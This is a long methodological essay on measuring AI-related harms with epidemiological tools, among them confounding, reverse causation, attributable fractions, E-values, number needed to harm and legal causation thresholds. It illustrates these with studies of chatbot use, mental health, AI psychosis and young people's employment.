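Reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome causes the exposure, is a serious possibility in surveys because they usually measure both at the same time. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Among daily AI users, 32.0% had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of other people. After adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.29 (95% interval 1.15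 to 1.46).

In the same data, about 12.5% of depressed respondents used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of the others, so depressed respondents were 1.3 times as likely to be daily users. Perlis and colleagues say their results are as consistent with depression causing AI use as with AI use causing depression.

For some exposures, reverse causation is almost certain. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. Anxious people have more health questions, so we would expect an association like this even if the AI's answers were excellent. The university states that the findings do not show cause and effect.

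Studies that follow people over time can show whether AI use or the harm came first. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. People who used the app more at the start tended to use it more a year later, and heavier use at that point was associated with lower well-being. But use at the start had no significant direct association with later well-being. Later use and well-being were measured in the same survey, so people may have kept using the app because they were unhappy.

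Psychiatric conditions can increase chatbot use at the same time as chatbot use worsens the conditions. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that people with psychiatric conditions are more often lonely, which leads them to use chatbots for longer, and that some of these conditions also make them easier to influence. A chatbot that agrees with a user's suspicions could strengthen them, and the user would then bring stronger suspicions to the next conversation. If this is right, vulnerable people use chatbots more and are also harmed more by each hour of use, so a single relative risk for everyone would be misleading.

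Ordinary adjustment works poorly when AI use and distress affect each other over time. Researchers need to adjust for this month's distress because it affects next month's use. But last month's use may have caused some of that distress, so adjusting for it can remove part of the effect they want to measure. Parikh and colleagues recommend methods designed for this situation, such as marginal structural models, which reweight people so that earlier distress no longer predicts later use. These methods require repeated measurements of both use and distress, and most AI studies have only one or two.

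### People missing from the data

Selection bias arises when the people in a study differ from those outside it in ways related to both exposure and harm. Company logs are an obvious example because they contain only users, and often only current ones. Suppose a harm affects 60 of 100,000 heavy users and 30 of 100,000 light users in a year. If half of the harmed heavy users then delete their accounts, a company that studies the accounts still active in December will find 30 cases in each group and a relative risk of about 1 instead of 2.

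People also drop out of surveys. Only 37% of the Character.AI users answered the second survey, and about a quarter of those who did had stopped using the app. If the people who became unhappiest left both the app and the study, the remaining data would make heavy use look safer than it is. The bias would go the other way if people left both because they had made new friends and lost interest.

### Adjustment and imitation trials

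If researchers know who is vulnerable in the invented population, they can compare users with non-users separately among vulnerable people and among everyone else, and both comparisons give the correct 1.5. Regression models can adjust for many characteristics at once. Propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person was to become a user, also do this by allowing researchers to match users with similar non-users.

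Adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured well. If a questionnaire identifies half of the vulnerable people, the relative risk is 1.5 among those it identifies but 3.2 among everyone else, because that group still contains 50,000 vulnerable people, most of whom are users.

Researchers can also adjust for too much. In the Character.AI study, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this time, the remaining association between use and well-being was no longer statistically significant. If the app harms users by replacing time with other people, this adjustment removes that harm from the estimate. But researchers need to make the adjustment if isolated people turn to the app, because isolation is then a confounder. The study measured use, time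 with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many other mistakes come from unclear rules about who counts as exposed and from when. Target trial emulation prevents some of them. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, and imitate it with existing records. A trial of chatbots and psychosis might enrol adults who have never had psychosis and haven't used a chatbot for six months. It would compare those who start daily use with those who don't, and follow both groups for a year from the same date.

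Without such a plan, a team might define users as people with at least a year of use and count their time from the first day of use. Anyone who fell ill in the second month and stopped would not count as a user, so use would appear safer than it is. Comparing long-standing users with non-users has a similar flaw, because people the chatbot harmed early on may have quit before the study began.

A study that imitates a randomized trial still lacks random assignment, so unmeasured vulnerability distorts its results as much as those of any other observational study. It also needs new users, who will become scarcer and less typical as AI spreads.

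### Checking for confounders that nobody measured

A negative control is a comparison in which AI cannot have had an effect. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it can't have caused psychiatric admissions in 2019. If today's chatbot users had been admitted 2.65 times as often in 2019 as today's non-users, researchers would know that much of a crude relative risk of 3.98 came from confounding. Dividing 3.98 by 2.65 gives the correct relative risk of 1.5, but only if vulnerability raises the risk of a 2019 admission and of a new psychosis by the same factor.

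Finding no difference in 2019 would be less informative, because 2019 admissions can't reveal a confounder that appeared later, such as a divorce last spring.

Researchers can also use a second exposure as a negative control. Perlis and colleagues found that personal use of AI was associated with more depressive symptoms, while use for work or school was not. This counts against the idea that all AI use is depressing, but it doesn't distinguish harm caused by personal conversations from a tendency of unhappy people to seek them out.

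The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for a whole association. For a relative risk (RR) above 1:

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

For a relative risk of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. A confounder could explain the association if it were 2.37 times as common among users as among non-users and also multiplied the risk of harm by 2.37. If one of these figures is larger, the other can be smaller.

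Because depression was common in the depression survey, the odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2, which gives an E-value of only 1.7. Earlier depression could easily be a strong enough confounder to explain the entire association. If it makes current depression four times as likely, it would need to be only about 30% more common among daily AI users to do so. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out the influence of earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

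Confounding could explain an association even when the E-value is high. The crude relative risk of 3.98 in the invented population has an E-value of 7.4. But vulnerability is 5.1 times as common among users and multiplies the risk by 20, and a confounder of that strength can produce a relative risk of up to 4.2 by itself, enough to explain the whole association. Whether an E-value is large enough depends on which confounders are likely to exist, which the formula doesn't take into account. The E-value also doesn't account for reverse causation or selection.

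### Comparing people with themselves

Comparing the same person at different times rules out confounding by anything that stays constant, such as genes, childhood or schooling, even if nobody measured it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. They surveyed participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

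Folk and Dunn's result depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. I would put more weight on the broader measure, which they describe as more stable, but the nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

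Changes in a person's life can still confound these comparisons. A man who loses his job may become lonely and start talking to a chatbot in the same month.

For sudden events, epidemiologists use case-crossover studies, which compare the days just before the event with an earlier period in the same person's life. Suppose researchers study 100 people admitted with a first psychosis. Forty used a chatbot heavily in the week before admission but not in a week three months earlier, and 16 did the reverse. The odds ratio is 40 divided by 16, or 2.5. However, patients often have symptoms for weeks before they seek care, so many of the 40 would already have been ill, and perhaps awake all night, when they began to use the chatbot heavily. The researchers would have to date the first symptoms, which is much harder than dating an admission.

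### Launches, bans and withdrawals

Another approach compares how two groups change over time. If the share of posts that express loneliness rises from 4% to 6% among new users of an app and from 4% to 5% among similar non-users, the difference-in-differences estimate is 1 percentage point. This method removes the effects of shared trends and of fixed differences between the groups. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the app.

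Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied 3,451 Reddit users who had mentioned the companion app Replika in phrases such as "my Replika". They used propensity scores to match these people with other Reddit users, including users of general chatbots and voice assistants, and compared posts from the year before and the year after the Replika users first posted in a Replika forum. Language about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and grief increased more among the Replika users.

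This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but people choose when to get a companion app. Someone who downloads one after a death or a breakup would probably have written more about loneliness anyway, and the increase in grief language suggests this may have happened to some users. The outcome is also based on what people wrote, not on a diagnosis.

Bans and outages avoid the problem of self-selection because users don't decide when they happen. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. But the effect of such a ban on a rare illness would be too small to detect. Suppose 3 million of a country's 50 million adults use a chatbot, and it raises their risk of psychosis from 20 to 30 per 100,000 a year. A four-week ban would prevent about 23 of 790 cases, but the national four-week total varies by about 28 in either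 direction by chance. Outages last only hours, so they could reveal only immediate effects, such as a change in calls to a crisis line.

For more common problems, researchers can randomly assign people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and paid them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the 14-day group also met more people in person. Some in that group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

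If loneliness follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would reduce the share of people above a high cut-off from 10% to about 8.4%. That would be one fewer very lonely person for every 61 who give up AI for two weeks, a large effect across hundreds of millions of users.

The estimate is fragile. In the 14-day group 86% finished the main study, compared with 74% in the one-day group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable by the end. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this with statistical weights and got similar results, but weights can adjust only for characteristics that participants had reported. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have made an effort to see people. The effect was no larger for those who had used AI for more hours a day, although it was larger for those who had held an account longer.

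An earlier trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did the opposite and introduced people to a chatbot. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The effect Zhao and colleagues found was about a quarter of that size, so the two results are compatible.

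### What the release of GPT-4o can show

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and most of the AI psychosis patients Bergson and colleagues counted at Vanderbilt fell ill after that date. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and found that posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after the release. Their monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

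This is good evidence that something changed in how people on the forum talked about ChatGPT, and the timing suggests that the AI model caused it. But the evidence about the cause is weaker than a graph might suggest. The statistical model allowed the trend to bend only at the dates of 12 major releases, so it would have assigned a change with some other cause to the nearest suitable release. Dai and colleagues write that they did not do the full analysis needed for causal claims. People also post about what they find new or moving, so a topic can spread faster on a forum than in people's lives.

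We can't estimate from the release how many people GPT-4o made ill, because the number of users kept growing, OpenAI introduced a new voice mode later in 2024, and the forum posts contain no diagnoses. A better study would use medical records to compare ChatGPT users with users of other chatbots before and after May 2024. Even with a million people in each group and a baseline of 20 cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, it could reliably detect only an increase of about 40% or more.

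*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, and ended developers' access in February 2026. Researchers could also use the temporary restoration to compare paying users with non-paying ones, but the people most attached to GPT-4o were probably more willing to pay for it. Losing a companion can also be distressing in itself, so a rise in crises after the withdrawal would not show that GPT-4o had been protecting people.

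### Young people's jobs

Economists have the same difficulty with job losses. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study, which the news site Head Topics described in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

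A general slump in hiring is one confounder that could explain why these findings differ. Employers worried about the economy often stop recruiting beginners before they dismiss anyone, so fewer young people are hired regardless of what AI can do. Jobs with little exposure to AI can serve as a negative control. If hiring of young people falls by 20% in exposed jobs and by 15% in the others, AI can explain at most a small part of the 20%, unless it also affects the other jobs indirectly. The Canadian result fits this explanation, although a similar fall in both kinds of job would be stronger evidence than a fall of unknown size.

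A slump confined to certain industries is harder to separate from AI's effect. Software development is highly exposed to AI, and technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose. Comparing young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs would make that cutback look like an effect of AI. Comparing them with older workers in the same jobs corrects for a cutback that affects all ages equally, but not for one that falls mainly on new recruits. A convincing study would need to compare employers that are in the same industry and have similar finances but adopted AI at different times. Even then, employers may adopt AI because they already plan to hire fewer people.

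Both findings could also be correct, because they measure different things. If the most exposed jobs employ a fifth of young workers, a 19% shortfall in those jobs is less than 4% of all youth employment, which could easily go unnoticed in national hiring figures.

Interference complicates the comparison further, because young people who can't find work in exposed jobs look for it elsewhere. Suppose 100,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 100,000 in other jobs. AI eliminates 10,000 of the exposed jobs, and half of the people who lose them find work in the other jobs. Employment is now 90,000 in exposed jobs and 105,000 in the others, a gap of 14%, but only 5,000 of the 200,000 people, or 2.5%, are out of work because of AI. To estimate the risk of losing work, economists would have to track individual young people across jobs, including those who never got a first job.

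## Choosing between the measures and avoiding their known errors

In the population with a vulnerable minority, 440,000 people use a chatbot. In one year, 388 people in the population have a first psychotic episode. Of these, 294 are users, and 98 of the users' cases would not have occurred without the chatbot. Researchers who know all these numbers still have to choose a measure.

| Measure | Question | In this population |
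| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative risk | How many times as high is the users' risk as it would be without the chatbot? | 1.5 |
| Risk difference | How much does the chatbot add to the average user's risk? | 22 per 100,000 per year |
| Number needed to harm (NNH) | How many people use the chatbot for a year for each extra case? | 4,500 |
| Attributable fraction among the exposed | What share of the users' cases is excess? | 33% |
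| Population attributable fraction (PAF) | What share of all cases is excess? | 25% |
| Excess cases | How many more people fall ill? | 98 per year |

Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the risk difference for people like them. The relative risk is 1.5 for everyone, but the chatbot adds 100 per 100,000 to a vulnerable person's yearly risk and only 5 per 100,000 to anyone else's. Researchers need the relative risk mainly to combine an effect from one study with a baseline from another.

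A health agency can use the PAF to decide which causes of psychosis to tackle first, but it needs the number of excess cases to compare psychosis with job loss, because the PAF doesn't depend on how common a harm is. For the same reason, the risk difference per world-year is better than the PAF for rare attacks.

Hildebrandt and colleagues describe "impact numbers", which express three of these measures in the form "one in N". The chatbot accounts for one extra case per 4,500 users, one in every 4 cases overall, and one in every 3 cases among users. All three figures describe the same 98 people, so a headline with "one in three" but no denominator could make readers think that a third of users fall ill.

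### The wrong formula for the PAF

Levin's formula for the population attributable fraction (PAF), p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)], is reliable only when nothing confounds the comparison between users and non-users. Here p, the share of people who use the chatbot, is 44%. The formula gives 18% with the adjusted relative risk of 1.5 and 57% with the crude relative risk of 3.98. The true PAF is 98 / 388, or 25%.

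The 57% is too high because it includes the effect of vulnerability in the effect of the chatbot. The 18% is too low because Levin's formula assumes that users who gave up the chatbot would have the same risk as the whole population would have without it. The population's risk would be 29 per 100,000, but the users' would be 44.5 because so many of them are vulnerable. The formula therefore gives only 64 excess cases.

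The formula that works uses the exposed share of the cases instead of the exposed share of the population:

PAF = share of cases exposed × (RR − 1) / RR

Users make up 294 of the 388 cases, or 75.8%, and a third of that is 25%. The relative risk in this formula has to be the adjusted one. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, credit the formula to the epidemiologist Miettinen, and also give a way to find the exposed share of the cases from summary figures:

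Share of cases exposed = p × crude RR / [1 + p(crude RR − 1)]

With p = 0.44 and a crude relative risk of 3.98, this is 1.75 / 2.31, again 75.8%. But the crude relative risk has to come from the population in question, because confounding can differ between countries.

The PAF can also be wrong if the chatbot affects some people more than others. Suppose it doubles the risk for vulnerable people and doesn't change it for anyone else. The average relative risk across the whole population is then 1.69, and Miettinen's formula gives a PAF of 32%. The true figure is 36%. The estimate is too low because vulnerable people make up a larger share of users than of the population. The formula gives the correct PAF if researchers use the relative risk among users, which is 1.82.

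Webster (2022), in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, shows that a Levin-style formula with adjusted relative risks underestimates the PAF when exposed people have more of the other risk factors, and overestimates it when they have fewer. The estimate would therefore be too low for companion apps if lonely people are more likely to use them, and too high for AI at work if well-educated people are more likely to use it. With a crude relative risk, Levin's formula can give a harmful product a negative PAF if its users are healthy enough to begin with.

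After a study of coal-fired power plants and lung cancer used a PAF, Khosravi and Mansournia (2019), in *Issues with incorrect computing of population attributable fraction (PAF)*, objected that confounding makes Levin's formula useless in practice. Lin and Chen (2019), in *Estimation and application of population attributable fraction in ecological studies*, replied that, for studies of aggregated data, the two formulas agree once the relative risks are unbiased. That can't be true in general, because in the invented population the relative risk of 1.5 is exactly right and the formulas still give 18% and 25%.

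The practical difference is often small, though. In Ferguson and colleagues' example about high blood pressure, Levin's formula gives 18.4% instead of 20%, and they think errors in measuring the exposure and the disease usually matter more. If daily AI use caused the whole adjusted association in the depression survey by Perlis and colleagues, it would account for 2.1% of depression by Miettinen's formula and 2.0% by Levin's. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about whether daily AI use caused any of the association.

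### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Suppose that one kind of delusion develops only in people who are predisposed to it and use a chatbot, and that 50 people develop it in a year. Removing either the chatbot or the predisposition would prevent all 50 cases. Each therefore has a PAF of 100%, and the two PAFs add up to 200%.

Causes more often overlap only partly. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, 9 of every 12 cases (75%) would not occur without smoking and 8 of every 12 (67%) would not occur without alcohol. The percentages add up to 142% because 6 of the 12 cases require both and are counted twice. Most harms have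 many causes, so the sum of the causes' shares has no upper limit.

So nobody can estimate AI's share by subtracting the shares of other causes from 100%. Rothman and Greenland describe a 1970s estimate that attributed up to 40% of cancers to people's work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet and alcohol and argued that much less than 40% was left to attribute to work. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by arguing that if genes account for 80% of psychoses, its product can account for at most 20%.

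How important a cause looks also depends on how much it varies in the population. Rothman and Greenland use the example of yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in certain strains of fowl and only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps one susceptible strain and varies the feed will blame the diet. If nearly everyone comes to use chatbots, researchers will be in the first farmer's position. They will see only predisposed people fall ill, and could conclude that chatbots play no part in the illness.

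Using overlapping shares to set compensation can make the payments exceed the loss. If a tobacco company paid 75% of a patient's losses and a drinks company 67%, the patient would receive about 142% of those losses. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, suggest separating cases due to one factor alone from those that need both. Of the 12 cases, 3 are due to smoking alone, 2 to alcohol alone and 6 to the combination, so the companies together would owe 11/12 of the losses. How to divide the 6 is a legal question that data can't settle, because each of those cases needed both exposures.

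### A PAF presumes an intervention

Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the common reading of a 25% PAF, "we could prevent a quarter of these cases", makes sense only if some intervention would quickly lower exposed people's risk to the unexposed level and change nothing else. In her example, persuading people to eat better and move more would affect deaths differently from giving everyone liposuction, even if both produced the same weight loss, and the PAF for obesity doesn't necessarily match either effect.

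The table applies this argument to the 388 cases of psychosis, with invented effects for each intervention.

| Intervention | Cases prevented | Share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All users stop, and do something harmless instead | 98 | 25% |
| A safeguard prevents half of the excess cases among vulnerable users | 40 | 10% |
| All users move to a rival chatbot that multiplies the risk by 1.3 | 39 | 10% |
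| The company withdraws the chatbot; half of the users stop and half move to a rival that multiplies the risk by 1.7 | 29 | 8% |
| All users move to the rival that multiplies the risk by 1.7 | 39 more cases | −10% |
| The chatbot spots early symptoms and gets vulnerable users to a doctor, which halves their current risk | 120 | 31% |

Only the first intervention matches the PAF. A regulator who withdrew the product because of the 25% could prevent less than a third of the cases expected. The PAF is also not an upper limit on the share of cases that can be prevented, because a chatbot that helped vulnerable people get treatment could leave them better off than if they had never used one.

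Levine also warns that a broad definition of exposure inflates the PAF. In an extreme case, researchers could report that being over 15 accounts for 100% of breast cancer. For a chatbot, suppose that the yearly risk of some harm is 20 per 100,000 for the half of the population who don't use it, 24 for the 40% who use it occasionally and 40 for the 10% who use it daily. The PAF is 8% if exposure means daily use and 15% if it means any use, although the average risk among the exposed is 40 per 100,000 under the first definition and only 27 under the second. An advocate could therefore widen the definition to make AI look like a larger cause of the harm, and a company could narrow it to make AI look like a smaller one.

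Levine wants epidemiologists to name the intervention they have in mind when they calculate PAFs, not to stop calculating them. This is particularly good advice for AI, because companies can change a chatbot's behaviour without withdrawing it, which they can't do with asbestos.

### Excess cases, caused cases and the courts

Both attributable fractions are excess fractions, which count only cases that would not have occurred within the study period without the exposure. The causal fraction, which Greenland and Robins call the etiologic fraction, also counts cases that would have occurred within that period anyway but that the exposure brought forward. Standard studies estimate only the excess fraction.

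Greenland and Robins illustrate the difference between the excess fraction and the causal fraction with a group of soldiers exposed to radiation. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with an expected 18, and six of the 24 cases occur in the last five years. The radiation may have made every leukaemia start five years early. Without it, those last six cases would have come after the 20 years were up, leaving 18, so the excess fraction is 25%. But the radiation harmed all 24 soldiers, so the causal fraction is 100%. Alternatively, the radiation may have caused six leukaemias and had no effect on the rest, in which case both fractions are 25%. Both possibilities produce the same counts, so a larger study would not distinguish between them; only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could.

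Similarly, the chatbot in the invented population may have helped cause only the 98 excess cases of psychosis, or it may have hastened all 294 cases among its users. The probability that it contributed to a randomly chosen case among users could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

For common harms, even the excess fraction depends on whether researchers use risks or rates. Suppose AI halves the time until each freelancer loses their main client, from an average of four years to two, and that the losses occur at a constant rate. The rate doubles, so the excess fraction calculated from rates is 50%. After four years, 86% of freelancers have lost the client, compared with 63% without AI, so the excess fraction calculated from risks is only 27%. Both fractions are well below 100%, although AI made every freelancer lose the client sooner. Greenland and Robins, who use lifespans in their version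 of this example, recommend measuring the time lost directly when timing matters, which here averages two years per freelancer. Estimating this average requires a good comparison group but no theory of how the harm comes about.

The distinction matters most in court, where the person suing in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The attributable fraction among the exposed, (RR − 1) / RR, passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, so some US courts have treated a doubled risk as sufficient proof. The legal blog Schachtman Law (2011) quotes a 1982 decision on the swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk at a given delay after the injection, there was "a greater than 50% chance" that it had caused a given case with that delay. The blog also lists a 1999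 appeals ruling that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

Epidemiologists and lawyers disagree about whether group studies can show what caused one person's disease. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for US judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) separate general causation (whether an exposure can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it did so in one person). They write that using group studies to decide specific causation is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", although courts have long done so. A later post on Schachtman Law defends the doubling rule and quotes scientific writers who endorsed it.

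The rule is reasonable in only one direction. The causal fraction can't be smaller than the excess fraction, so a relative risk above 2 in a sound study means the exposure contributed to more than half of the cases in that group. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that it contributed to less than half. In the leukaemia example, the relative risk is only 1.33, yet the radiation may have harmed everyone who fell ill. Greenland and Robins conclude that courts using the excess fraction are biased against the people suing.

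An all-or-nothing threshold also produces odd compensation totals. With a relative risk of 1.5, the chatbot company would pay nothing, although its product caused at least 98 psychoses. With a relative risk of 2.1, it would have to compensate all 412 users who fell ill, of whom 216 are excess cases. Greenland and Robins discuss the alternative of paying every exposed patient the attributable fraction of their loss. At a relative risk of 1.5 and a loss of $1 million each, the 294 users who fell ill would receive about $333,000 each, a total of $98 million. That equals $1 million for each of the 98 excess cases, but it would be too little if the chatbot had hastened everyone's illness.

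A group average may not apply to the individual in a court case. A relative risk of 2.1 for all users could combine a relative risk of 4 for people who talk to the chatbot all night with 1.1 for people who ask it for recipes. Chatbot cases have an advantage over radiation cases because the conversations often survive. A transcript in which the chatbot confirms a delusion is evidence about that user, while a leukaemia patient's blood test can't provide comparable evidence about radiation. The transcript still doesn't show what would have happened without the conversation.

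### Why no model has a single NNH

The NNH depends on the baseline risk, so a figure such as 10,000 is not a fixed property of a model. If a chatbot raised rates of psychosis by half from those that Jongsma and colleagues found, its NNH would be about 33,000 in Santiago and 4,300 in Paris.

The NNH also depends on how long researchers follow people. The table compares a chatbot that raises the rate of psychosis from 20 to 30 per 100,000 a year with the AI that halves the time until freelancers lose their main client. Both effects continue as long as people are exposed.

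| Follow-up | NNH for psychosis | NNH for losing the main client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 5.8 |
| 3 years | 3,300 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 13 |
| 20 years | 500 | 150 |

The NNH for the rare harm falls steadily as extra cases accumulate, while the NNH for the common harm falls and then rises, because almost every freelancer would eventually have lost the client even without AI. After 20 years, this measure makes AI look nearly harmless, although many people have lost years of income because of it. An NNH is therefore meaningless without a stated time period, and for common harms a long period can be as misleading as a short one.

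The relative risk isn't a constant either. Greenland and Robins point out that such measures apply to particular populations under particular conditions, because an exposure's effect depends on what else is present. Suppose everyone's baseline risk of psychosis is 20 per 100,000 a year, and a chatbot raises it to 120 in isolated people only. Where 10% of users are isolated, the average risk among users is 30 per 100,000, the relative risk is 1.5 and the NNH is 10,000. Where 30% are isolated, the average risk is 50, the relative risk is 2.5 and the NNH is 3,300. Under the doubling rule, users could win a lawsuit only in the second population, even though the chatbot is the same in both.

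Evaluators can deal with this by publishing the risk difference separately for the groups in which it differs most, along with the baseline risk and the time period. Others can then calculate the NNH for their own population, though they would need to repeat the study if the model, its users or how they use it changed much.

### People helped and people harmed

Like the NNH, the other measures in the first table reflect only the net effect. If a chatbot causes some cases of psychosis and prevents an equal number, the relative risk is 1 and the PAF is 0%.

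Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 100,000 of them are isolated. For isolated people, it raises the yearly risk from 200 to 290 per 100,000, perhaps by agreeing with their suspicions. For the other 900,000, it lowers the risk from 20 to 10 per 100,000, perhaps by helping them sleep or see a doctor sooner. The first group has 90 more cases a year and the second has 90 fewer, so the total stays at 380. Withdrawing the chatbot would not change that total. A regulator who saw only the average would have no reason to ask for a safeguard that removed the harm to isolated people and kept the benefit to everyone else, even though it would reduce the total to 290.

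The net change in risk only loosely limits how many cases a chatbot could have caused or prevented. If the risk is 20 per 100,000 with and without the chatbot, the chatbot could have caused anything from none to all of the users' cases, as long as it prevented equally many. To narrow that range, researchers can compare its effects in groups defined before a trial starts, such as isolated people and others. They should choose only a few groups, because at the usual 5% threshold, an average of one in 20 will show a "significant" effect by chance even if AI has no effect in any of them.

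Attributable fractions are not meaningful where AI mostly reduces harm. Waymo's cars, for example, had a relative risk of 0.15 for injury crashes, which gives an attributable fraction among the exposed of −567%. Hildebrandt and colleagues note that epidemiologists instead use the preventable fraction for protective exposures. For Waymo, it is 1 − 0.15, or 85%.

Whether to combine benefits and harms into one figure depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release or withdraw a product needs the net effect, because both the people helped and the people harmed count. Safeguard designers need separate figures, as does anyone who cares whether the people harmed are also the ones who benefit. If the benefits and harms differ in kind, combining them also requires a judgement about how much each matters, and readers who disagree with that judgement can recalculate the net effect only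 if they have both figures.

Benefits need the same standard of evidence as harms. Subtracting the 32 Danish patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively from the 38 who seemed to have been harmed would not show a net harm to six people, because constructive use is not the same as avoiding an illness and neither count has a comparison group. A company that wants credit for the people its chatbot has helped should estimate how many of them would have got better without it, using the same period and comparator as for the people harmed.

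## Reporting the numbers and using them in decisions

Readers can check a risk estimate only if the evaluators publish the baseline risk and say who the users were, what AI was compared with, and which numbers are judgements.

### A form for checking a risk estimate

The table shows what a reader needs in order to check an estimate, with the entries for Active Site's laboratory trial.

| Field | Active Site trial |
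| --- | --- |
| Exposure and version | Leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without biology filters, plus the internet; GPT-5 from about the sixth week |
| Comparator | The internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked |
| Population and unit | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience; one person |
| Outcome | Completing all three core tasks, a harmless proxy for a step towards a weapon |
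| Time horizon | Eight weeks |
| Baseline risk and its source | 6.6% (5 of 76), from the control group |
| Risk with the exposure | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Risk difference | −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −8.8 to +6.1) |
| Relative risk | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Yearly risk of an attack, with and without AI | |
| Assumptions used to reach a population | |
| Measured | Completions, graded by scientists who did not know who had AI |
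| Judged | That these tasks resemble the difficult parts of making a dangerous virus |

A public health agency would look first at the two blank cells. An analyst can fill them with a risk model, as Righetti did for a hypothetical trial, but should then mark each input as measured or estimated by judgement. In his model for science graduates, one of the six inputs would come from a trial and the other five from judgement.

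Waymo's researchers could fill in every row because they measure the harm itself, injury crashes, rather than a proxy for it. Under "judged", they would mainly list the correction for crashes that human drivers never reported.

The form has no row for the number needed to harm (NNH), since readers can calculate it from the risk difference.

### What existing standards cover

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people. Both draw on the example of CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting medical trials.

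| Field | STREAM | Trial guidelines | CONSORT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure and version | Exact model version and active safeguards | AI tool, with a fixed model version | Treatment details; AI version in the extension CONSORT-AI |
| Comparator | Human baseline, or another comparison with a reason | Yes | Yes |
| Population | Only the people in the human baseline | Target population and sample, described separately | Eligibility and setting |
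| Time horizon | Not on the checklist | Study period | When researchers measured the outcome |
| Risk in both groups | Scores, not risks | Results and number of people per group | Results per group |
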